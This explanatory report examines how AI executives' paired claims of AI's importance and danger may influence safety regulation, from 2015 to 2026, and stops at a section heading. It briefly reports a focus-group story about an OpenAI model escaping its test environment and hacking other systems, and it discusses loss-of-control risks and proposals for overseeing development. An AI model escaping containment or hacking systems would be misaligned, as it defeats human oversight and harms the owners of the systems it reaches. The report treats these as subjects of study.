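# How AI executives' claims of world-historic importance shape safety regulation

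## How could an executive's warning affect regulation?

Since the mid-2010s, the leaders of companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have often told the public both that the technology will change the world more than almost any before it and that it could do grave or even fatal harm. Dual framing is the pairing of these two claims. Many of these leaders run frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Safety laws would bind these companies first, so leaders who warn about AI are also taking part in a debate over their own regulation. Political scientists and communication researchers have studied some of the steps between such a statement and a law, but most of their work tests messages about risk in general rather than messages from executives.

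In February 2023, about three months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, chief executive Sam Altman published the essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* on the company's website. He described the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, as "perhaps the most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history". The essay as a whole contains all four parts of a dual-framing statement: a claim of importance, a warning, a reason for building the technology anyway, and a policy request.

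### The four parts of the message

Altman's claim of importance is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could increase abundance, speed up the world economy and help discover new science. AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though Altman defines it a little more strongly, as systems "generally smarter than humans". Altman warned almost immediately afterwards of misuse, "drastic accidents" and social disruption, and later added that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could do "grievous harm to the world". Altman acknowledged that some people in the field think these risks are fictitious, but said OpenAI would operate as if they were existential, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects.

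Despite his warning, Altman argued that OpenAI should keep developing AGI because the benefits are too great for society to give it up forever, even if it could. He said that releasing weaker systems step by step would give people time to adapt and governments time to write rules. He also argued that safety research needs powerful models, since OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable ones.

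Altman's policy requests are more modest than his warning. He wanted independent audits before companies release new systems, and public standards for when a developer should halt a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or withdraw a model from use. He suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase their computing power. He also wanted major governments to have "insight" into training runs above a certain size, the only request that mentions governments. Companies could arrange the audits and the limit on computing power among themselves, and Altman didn't say who would set the standards. The essay therefore supports demands for law and for corporate self-restraint about equally well.

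Not every warning has all four parts. For instance, the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed in May 2023 contains no promise and no reason for building AI.

### Framing, salience and credibility

Three concepts from communication research help explain what an executive's warning might do. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that a communicator frames a subject by selecting some aspects of it and making them prominent, in a way that favours a particular view of the problem, its causes, who deserves blame or credit, and the remedy. Scholars still disagree about the exact definition, as de Vreese and Lecheler note in *Framing Theory*, but a framing effect is roughly a change in people's judgement caused by which aspects of an issue a message stresses.

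Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. In one version, a first programme would save 200 people for certain, while a second offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this version, 72 percent chose the certain option. In the other version, Kahneman and Tversky described the certain option as one in which 400 people would die. The facts were the same, but only 22 percent chose it. An executive usually frames an issue more loosely, by changing which facts the audience considers. Entman also cites two survey results on AIDS that are a closer parallel. Most people supported the rights of patients when the question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

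What a frame omits also matters. Entman writes that in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, the news offered two remedies, war soon or sanctions first with war likely later, and hardly mentioned negotiation. Altman's essay similarly narrows the choice. He mentions a permanent halt to AGI once, calling it neither possible nor desirable, and the rest of the discussion is about how to build it. But Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, because people interpret texts through the ideas they already hold.

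Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems that people or politicians think important. Entman uses the word more narrowly, for how noticeable or memorable a text makes a piece of information. In the classic study of news coverage and salience, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The issues these voters considered most important closely matched those that dominated the news. McCombs and Shaw used the term "agenda-setting" for the media's influence on which issues people think about, whether or not coverage also changes their opinions on those issues.

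Pollsters measure an issue's salience differently from support for a policy. To measure salience, Gallup (2026) asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" A person can worry about AI, favour strict rules for it, and still answer "inflation". In July 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 80 percent of US adults supported a federal power to block risky AI systems. Yet *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities before that autumn's midterm elections. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff that April, 6 percent expected AI or data centers to be among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93 percent expected inflation to be. On these figures,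 a member of Congress could regulate AI with public support but would have little electoral reason to hurry.

Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy an audience considers a speaker. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students believed it came from Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and others believed it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. About 94 percent of students rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, while about 1 percent rated *Pravda* trustworthy. Across four topics, a net 23.0 percent of cases moved towards the article's position when the source was credible, compared with 6.6 percent when it was not,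 although students learned the same number of facts either way.

Four weeks later the gap had closed. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, apparently because students no longer connected the argument with its source. Hovland and Weiss expected no such rise for a distrusted speaker when people associate the speaker and the position so closely that they recall one when they think of the other, as they may well do with Altman and AI.

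Hovland and Weiss asked their students only about trustworthiness, but it is important to separate trust from expertise when judging AI executives, who know their systems better than almost anyone outside the company and also profit from those systems. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, asked US adults whose guidance on AI safety they trusted. The favoured sources included university researchers, international bodies and independent technology journalists, while one in five respondents trusted nobody.

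### From a speech to an outcome

An executive's warning could affect at least three things: how strongly and how soon the public and lawmakers want binding rules (regulatory urgency), the limits companies set for themselves without being legally required to (self-governance), and public trust in the companies.

When an executive's warning makes regulation more urgent, the effect usually begins with media coverage. Few people read Altman's essay, and those who read about it did not all get the same message. The Decoder's *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training* led with the policy request, while Marketing AI Institute's *ChatGPT’s Creator Sounds the Alarm About Superintelligent AI* led with the warning. Bareis (2026) argues in *Ask Me Anything*, a study of how ChatGPT became a sensation, that technology leaders cannot create that much attention alone and depend on journalists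 and users to spread it. If the coverage raises public concern and AI becomes a high enough priority for voters, lawmakers have a reason to act. Executives also testify to legislatures and meet officials in private, so they can persuade a committee chair without moving public opinion.

A warning can also lead a company to govern itself, though less directly. It gives journalists, employees and customers a standard to hold the company to. Altman's essay also listed existing limits: a cap on shareholders' returns, a nonprofit board that could override profit interests, and a commitment to assist other developers late in the race to AGI instead of competing with them. Public concern might push a company to keep such promises, and the prospect of a law might push it harder. But if lawmakers take the promises as a reason to wait, that pressure could weaken.

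Outsiders often can't tell which of these has happened. According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of AI risk reporting by the world's largest companies, most of them don't publicly acknowledge any AI risk, so a regulator can't distinguish a company that manages its risks quietly from one that doesn't manage them. The sample extends well beyond AI developers, but regulators face the same difficulty with developers because they can see what these companies say but not much of what they do.

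Trust depends on how the audience explains the warning to itself. Listeners may take it as candour, which would raise trust, or as evidence that the company is knowingly making something dangerous. They may also suspect self-interest, especially when the speaker goes on to propose rules. In the Verasight poll 43 percent of adults thought that industry-drafted regulations mainly serve the companies, and 9 percent that they mainly protect the public. (Political scientists call it regulatory capture when rules do end up serving the industry.)

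The three outcomes need not change together. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed a nationally representative US survey from 2023. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing or banning its development, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions. A warning that frightened listeners and also made the speaker seem honest could therefore raise support for regulation through fear and lower it through trust. These are correlations, however, and people who already dislike regulation may simply be more willing to trust companies.

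### Why cause is hard to establish

Executives' warnings usually coincide with other events that could affect public opinion. Bareis notes that ChatGPT had gained 100 million users by the month of Altman's essay, so people who grew more worried about AI that spring may have been reacting to the product rather than the essay. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than that model. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) treats the letter as one of the moments when fear entered public discussion.

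Polls cannot separate the effect of executives' warnings from other influences on public opinion. In March 2026, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) blamed executives' bleak forecasts for AI's unpopularity and cited an NBC News poll in which 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively, but that figure doesn't show what caused voters' attitudes. The same article mentioned that the technology was improving and elections were approaching. A month later, Fortune (2026) attributed the backlash to warnings about jobs, the threat of higher electricity bills and dangers for children. People could worry about electricity bills and children without hearing from an executive. Executives can also speak about danger because the public is already anxious or a bill is already on its way.

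Researchers who test messages directly can run into the same problem. For Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), focus groups reacted to messages on AI risk that summer. The most persuasive story began with present harms, then described a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. Because the story included the incident, nobody can tell how persuasive the catastrophe would have been without it.

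Experiments solve the timing problem by assigning messages at random, so differences in people's answers can be attributed to the messages. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. But the exposure lasted minutes, participants saw no rebuttals, and no executive delivered the message.

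Surveys taken soon after people hear a message can overstate its lasting effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who attended a Harvard event about a book on extinction from AI. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent after it. They had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. A survey taken at the event also can't show what they believed a month later, and Hovland and Weiss found that opinions had shifted again four weeks after a message.

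A test of the full effect would vary both the message and the speaker. Participants would read the promise, the warning or both, attributed to either an executive or a university scientist. Researchers could then see whether a warning has more or less influence when it comes from someone who sells the product.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, came fairly close to testing how an executive's warning affects support for regulation. They showed American adults either a favourable or an unfavourable text about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist. The unfavourable text raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points on a scale from -100 to 100, and the messenger made almost no difference. However, neither messenger had a stake in AI, and no participant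 read both texts. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, includes AI companies among six sources of a warning, in an experiment with 635 Chinese adults who each looked at a mock social media post for 40 seconds. Its main measures are trust, credibility and fear, and do not include support for regulation.

Even the ideal experiment could measure only effects on public opinion, because researchers cannot randomly assign speeches to legislatures or boardrooms. The evidence about effects on lawmakers and companies comes from case histories, which follow a single law or company promise through hearings, drafts and announcements. A case history can establish that a senator quoted an executive, or that a bill contains something an executive had asked for. It is much harder to show that the request changed the bill. If a bill requires independent audits, its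 drafters may have taken the idea from Altman, from academics who had proposed it earlier, or from another industry's rules, and they might have written the same clause if Altman had never published the essay.

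## What did AI executives say from 2016 to mid-2023?

Altman had been warning about AI for eight years before he published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, and his early warnings were blunter than the essay. In the years between, technology executives disagreed widely about the danger. Elon Musk told American governors that AI threatened civilisation, while Mark Zuckerberg called such talk irresponsible. Most executives were vaguer about what they wanted governments to do than about the technology itself.

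### Altman's warnings in 2015

In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman ran Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups. In a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that a system pursuing some unrelated goal might wipe people out without malice because it could use their resources, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands.

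Altman made unusually detailed policy proposals in a second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*. He called on all governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI systems, and thought the United States would need a new agency to do so. Regulators would look for groups anywhere in the world that seemed to be training such a system, and companies would periodically show officials what their systems could do. Past a certain point, the law might require developers to work on computers with no network connection, have a human approve each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. Altman also wanted the first superhuman system to have a built-in rule against harming humanity, though he admitted that nobody knew how to do this. He generally thought that governments over-regulated technology, as Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon*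 (2015) noted that week, but he made an exception for threats to human survival.

The second post mentions benefits only briefly. Altman wrote that superhuman AI could solve many of humanity's serious problems, but he did not consider that the default outcome. He especially thanked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, for comments on the drafts.

In June 2015, Altman told an Airbnb conference that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that people would build great companies before then, as Weinberger reported in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (2015). Altman added that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

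### The Partnership on AI, Musk and Zuckerberg

The large technology companies were much calmer. On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced the Partnership on AI, a joint nonprofit that would do research and recommend good practice. DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wrote that AI had "the potential for transformative, positive impact in the world" in the laboratory's own account of the launch, *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016). An IBM researcher called AI the defining technology of the century in the founders' press release, which appears in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016).

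The founders of the Partnership on AI described the dangers of AI as "challenges". In the Partnership's *Tenets*, members promised to protect people's privacy and security, to make AI systems reliable, and to oppose uses that would violate human rights. None of the eight tenets mentions a catastrophe. The founders asked nothing of governments, and in their press release they ruled out lobbying. They gave half the board seats to people from outside the companies. The Partnership was therefore an early form of self-governance, and its founders did not use alarming claims to justify it.

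Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and had helped to found OpenAI, took the opposite approach at a meeting of US governors in Rhode Island on 15 July 2017. He said a great deal about AI's power but nothing about its benefits. When Nevada's governor asked whether robots would take everyone's jobs, Musk replied that robots would "do everything better than us", but that he had a bigger worry. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) quotes him calling AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", which he said car accidents and faulty drugs had never been.

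Musk argued that competition made AI regulation necessary. In the transcript from e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, he said that a company that doesn't build AI will lose to a competitor that does, and that its shareholders will demand to know why if it slows down alone. He argued that only a regulator can make every company "pause and make sure this is safe", and let them continue once it is satisfied. He said regulators usually arrive after accidents, a public outcry and years of corporate resistance, which he thought would be too late for AI. According to GeekWire, he wanted the federal government to set up an agency immediately.

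Some of the politicians present doubted it was wise to regulate a technology still in development. Musk answered that the first step was only for government to gain "insight" into current research (KPBS, *Elon Musk Warns Governors*, 2017). "Once there is awareness, people will be extremely afraid," he said. By early August he had added what Fortune (2017) called "a dose of pragmatism" to his usual gloom.

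Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), responded in a live broadcast eight days after the governors' meeting. He said he didn't understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called their behaviour "pretty irresponsible". He predicted that AI would bring many improvements to people's lives within five to ten years (Axios, 2017). He had not named Musk, but Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of AI was "limited". Many AI experts agreed with Zuckerberg at the time, according to Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*.

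Musk and Zuckerberg had disagreed before the broadcast. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an essay that collects technology leaders' statements on extinction, recounts a private meeting in 2014 from a book by the journalist Cade Metz. Zuckerberg had invited Musk to persuade him to tone down his warnings. By Metz's account, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm by moving suddenly into AI. If the account is right, at least one executive tried early on to prevent warnings about AI because he believed they could bring regulation.

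### Google and OpenAI, 2018 to 2020

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, made the most famous claim of AI's importance in January 2018, when he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI was "probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on" and more profound than electricity or fire. In a television interview that month, which Android Authority reported, he said that fire "kills people, too", but that people learned to use it and had to overcome its downsides. The analogy is both a warning and a reassurance, because everyone knows that people mastered fire. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018) contrasts his optimism at Davos with the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning of extinction.

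Pichai asked governments for international cooperation on the scale of the Paris climate agreement, and he said that countries should "demilitarize AI". He did not propose a particular treaty or law, and demilitarisation would restrict armies far more than it would restrict Google's consumer business.

OpenAI's Charter, published that April, paired promise and warning more formally. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and said OpenAI's mission was to make sure that AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI feared that the late stages of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It therefore committed to stop competing with another careful developer and help it instead, typically if that developer had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Altman mentioned this commitment again in 2023.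 The Charter contains no requests to governments. OpenAI's stated reason for building the technology itself was that safety advocacy would not be enough without leading-edge systems.

OpenAI's tone was milder in Congress. Nine days after the Charter, its strategy and communications director, Jack Clark, testified before a House subcommittee. Clark (2018) opened by describing "a dramatic future ahead of us, filled with opportunities and challenges". He focused on ethics, jobs, and measuring and forecasting AI progress, and presented success in these areas as a way to keep the United States competitive.

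In February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release only a much smaller version of GPT-2, its language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). The company said it was withholding the full model because people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate phishing emails. These dangers were more immediate and far less severe than extinction. The benefits OpenAI listed, such as writing assistants and better translation, were also modest.

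OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. In May it released a version with 345 million parameters and shared larger ones with security researchers, which it called staged release. It acknowledged that many others could already build something as capable as the 345-million version. By then, critics had objected to how OpenAI made its case. The EFF, a digital-rights group, thought the company's release strategy could have been much better, and pointed to the risks of "hinting about dangers without backing them up". OpenAI asked governments to consider monitoring AI's effects on society and measuring how fast its capabilities improve. In a footnote it suggested that politicians might want to penalise misuse.

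Pichai became more specific in January 2020, when the European Union was preparing AI legislation. In a *Financial Times* article, he wrote that AI "needs to be regulated" and was "too important not to" be, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The harms he named were deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio) and "nefarious uses of facial recognition"; he did not mention a threat to humanity. He asked for a "proportionate approach" that would weigh risks against benefits, and offered Europe's existing privacy law, which Google already had to follow, as a model. In a speech in Brussels the same day, he urged the United States and the EU to coordinate their rules, according to *A.I. needs to be regulated* (Drozdiak, 2020). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) interpreted the *Financial Times* article as a sign that Google wanted a say in the rules.

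### The statements of early 2023

In 2015, Altman had begun with the threat and doubted that a good outcome was likely. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which he published in February 2023, began with the benefits. He had also dropped the agency with powers of inspection and instead asked for government "insight", the same word Musk had used with the governors. The essay did contain one idea that could have slowed OpenAI down. Altman wrote that a slower transition to superintelligence would be "easier to make safe", and that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

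The Future of Life Institute's pause letter followed a month later. The signatories, who soon numbered more than 1,000, warned of "an out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds". They wanted governments to impose a pause if companies did not quickly agree to one. Musk signed, and so did Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks on which modern AI depends. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign, and few others at the leading laboratories did.

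Pichai repeated his comparison with fire on the American programme *60 Minutes* on 16 April. *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he asked for laws that would punish people for harmful deepfakes. In a less prominent part of the interview, asked about the downsides, he answered that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". The programme's voice-over then explained this as control over disinformation and fake images, so viewers heard a possible warning about humanity's future as a warning about fake images. *Obsolete* notes that it isn't clear whether Pichai meant something so limited.

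OpenAI's requests became firmer in May 2023. Altman told a Senate subcommittee that AI needed regulation and supported government licences for the makers of the most advanced models. Later that month he and two colleagues proposed an international body for superintelligence, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes. They wrote that superintelligence would have greater potential benefits and harms than earlier technologies. But they wanted models below "a significant capability threshold" to be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". A writer at the blog Jabberwocking called the plan "pie in the sky", arguing that superintelligence was the better part of 20 years away, while Altman and his colleagues thought AI might surpass experts in most fields within ten.

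The extinction statement followed on 30 May. In one sentence, its signatories urged the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and shared the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

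The statement leaves out almost everything a lawmaker would need. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out on the day that it doesn't explain how AI might cause extinction, how likely that is, what anyone should do about it or who should be responsible. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that this was deliberate, because a long list of possible interventions would have diluted the message and the organisers wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the details. He also described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced such worries only in private. The drawback of leaving out the details is that someone who favoured a ban and someone who favoured a little more research funding could both sign.

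The heads of the three laboratories did not sign the letter calling for a pause, which would have interrupted their work, but they did sign a statement that required nothing of them. Self-interest could explain this, but so could a real disagreement about pauses, since someone who accepted Altman's February case for continuing development might expect a pause to do harm.

### Specialised laboratories and large technology companies

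OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic existed to build advanced AI, and by May 2023 all three leaders had publicly put its dangers in the same class as nuclear war. But most of the specialised laboratories' statements in this survey came from OpenAI, and many of those came from Altman. Hassabis appears mainly as a signatory, while Amodei read Altman's drafts in 2015 and co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement.

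The heads of the largest technology companies mostly dismissed the danger or avoided the subject. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Tim Cook of Apple supported regulation in a television interview in June 2023 but did not answer a question about extinction. Prakash reports that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had also called for regulation by that spring. But in November 2023, Huang told the *New Yorker* that he had never worried about the technology.

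In a February 2023 interview, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, agreed that "runaway AI, if it happens, it's a real problem", and proposed starting with uses where humans were clearly in charge. But by the middle of the year he said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast", and hoped for something bigger than the industrial revolution, as Pillay recalls in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* (2025). Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, nevertheless signed the extinction statement.

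Google was also divided. Hassabis signed the extinction statement, while Pichai, who ran the parent company, talked mostly about deepfakes. Musk doesn't fit neatly into either group. He gave the starkest warnings of anyone in these years while running companies that made cars and rockets, although Tesla's self-driving software depended on AI.

### How often promise and warning appeared together

The table lists the main statements by executives and their companies from 2016 to May 2023. It omits the pause letter, because most of its signatories did not run AI companies.

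| Date | Speaker and occasion | Claim of importance | Warning | Request to governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Founders of the Partnership on AI | Transformative benefits | "Challenges" such as privacy | None |
| July 2017 | Musk, to US governors | Robots will do everything better than people | Risk to civilisation | An agency that can make all companies pause |
| July 2017 | Zuckerberg, live broadcast | Many improvements within ten years | None | None |
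| January 2018 | Pichai, Davos and television | More profound than fire or electricity | Fire kills people too | Paris-style cooperation, demilitarised AI |
| April 2018 | OpenAI, Charter | AI that outperforms people at most valuable work | A race without time for safety | None |
| February 2019 | OpenAI, GPT-2 | Significant effects on society | Fake news, impersonation, phishing | Monitoring of AI's effects and progress |
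| January 2020 | Pichai, article and Brussels speech | Too important not to regulate | Deepfakes, facial recognition | Proportionate rules, coordinated between the US and EU |
| February 2023 | Altman, essay | Perhaps the most important project in history | Possibly existential risk | Insight into large training runs |
| April 2023 | Pichai, *60 Minutes* | More profound than fire or electricity | Loss of control, deepfakes | Laws against harmful deepfakes |
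| May 2023 | Altman and colleagues, OpenAI post | More powerful than earlier technologies | Harms on the same scale | International agency for superintelligence |
| May 2023 | Laboratory heads and others, extinction statement | None | Extinction | No specific measure |

Six of the eleven statements combine a claim that AI will transform the world with a warning of grave harm, if Pichai's remark about fire counts as such a warning. Five of the six, all from OpenAI or Google, also include a promise of benefits. The sixth is Musk's, who promised the governors none. Three other statements, including the one on GPT-2, mention only limited harms.

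These proportions don't show how executives usually talked, because journalists and historians remember striking statements, and a routine product launch with no warning in it would not be on the list. A more systematic study, Pérez-Urbina's *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), also found a wide range of positions among AI executives.

Altman's 2015 proposals remain the most detailed of these requests, and he made them before he had an AI company to regulate. After that, the most common request was for governments to monitor AI. Musk wanted this as a first step, OpenAI asked for it in 2019, and Altman asked for it again in 2023. Monitoring places little burden on a company, although a regulator would probably need it before doing anything stricter. Some of the other requests would mainly have restricted other groups, such as armies or the makers of deepfakes. Only Musk asked for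 a regulator that could stop every developer at once.

By May 2023 Altman publicly supported licences and an international agency, both for systems more advanced than most of those on the market. The European Union was already drafting a law that would also cover existing products. Altman said the proposals went too far and threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe, but soon partly retracted the threat, DW reported.

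## What have AI executives said since mid-2023?

For more than two years after the extinction statement, the best-known essays by AI executives were mainly about AI's benefits. In 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic returned to grave warnings and made much more specific requests to governments. By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a government agency with the power to stop a company from training a model.

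Amodei had asked for strict rules before. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help people make biological weapons. He said new models should have to pass safety tests, some run by outside experts, before developers could release them. He compared powerful models to cars and aeroplanes, which are very useful but can kill people if they are badly designed.

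### The hopeful essays of 2024 and 2025

In *The Intelligence Age*, published in September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away and that AI would eventually help people repair the climate and settle in space. He conceded that the story would not be entirely positive, but the main harm he discussed was disruption to jobs. He asked for infrastructure rather than safety rules, warning that if the world built too few chips and power plants, AI would become a scarce resource that countries fight over and that mostly serves the rich.

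The following month, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He explained that he had said little about AI's benefits until then because market forces would probably deliver many of them anyway, while the size of the risks depended on what people did, and because a company head who promises wonders can sound like a propagandist. He thought most people underestimated both the benefits and the risks. He mainly asked democracies to stay ahead in AI and keep advanced chips from their adversaries, which would not have restricted American developers.

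At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Pichai described AI as the biggest technological shift of our lifetimes and suggested that the greatest risk might be missing out on it.

Altman returned to superintelligence that June in *The Gentle Singularity*. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote, comparing AI progress to crossing the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can return. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expected the world to become rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before. He thought developers should first solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to act reliably on what people really want), then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He wanted society to start discussing what limits to set on such systems, but he did not propose a law.

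### Did the warnings soften as the companies grew?

Altman's public statements about AI have clearly changed. His 2024 and 2025 essays barely discussed the threat to human survival that had dominated his 2015 posts, and in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before AI releases would be disastrous.

Amodei's warnings did not soften in the same way. In 2025 he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. But that year Anthropic supported laws in California and New York that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, much less than the compulsory tests he had wanted in 2023.

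In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei explained this as a matter of timing. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules could have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. He said Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary rules, where requirements that matter little can take up 95 percent of the effort. He also thought most policymakers would not have accepted anything stricter. He did not mention that in 2023 he had asked for tests before release.

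Politics may have mattered too. At the Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance told other governments that worrying about safety would not win the AI race. An executive who wanted influence in Washington that year had good reason to talk about something other than safety.

The companies' growth cannot fully explain the pattern, because the warnings became severe again when the companies were larger than ever. Amodei published his most far-reaching proposals less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

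### Amodei's essays of January and June 2026

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January. He wrote that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and doubted that its institutions were mature enough to use it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised the essay as a warning of civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and intelligently. Amodei's main image was "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates and working together at machine speed. Quartz counted 12 uses of the phrase.

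Amodei presented this transition as "inevitable", so the essay was about how to survive powerful AI rather than whether to build it. Among other remedies, he proposed that developers train models on a written constitution of values and principles, as Anthropic does, and that they monitor their models constantly and publish what they find. He made a modest request of lawmakers, writing that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) nevertheless recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

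By June, Amodei no longer thought transparency was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable" in the preceding months. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and thought serious risks from AI acting on its own might come soon after.

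Amodei proposed to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations inspected by the government. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. If the results showed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, the government could block the model's release. Amodei also wanted protections against political favouritism, because an official could use this power against a company they disliked.

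The proposal applied only to the release of models, not to their training. Amodei thought governments should wait before going further, although he wrote that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

In the same essay, Amodei asked for looser regulation. He feared that drug regulators would be too slow for a flood of AI-designed medicines, and suggested that they prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some experiments. For workers, he suggested policies such as wage insurance, which covers part of the lost income when someone has to take a lower-paid job. He also wrote that people worry about AI because they "correctly perceive that its risks are real", and rejected the view, popular in the industry, that AI merely needs better marketing.

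### The three plans of July

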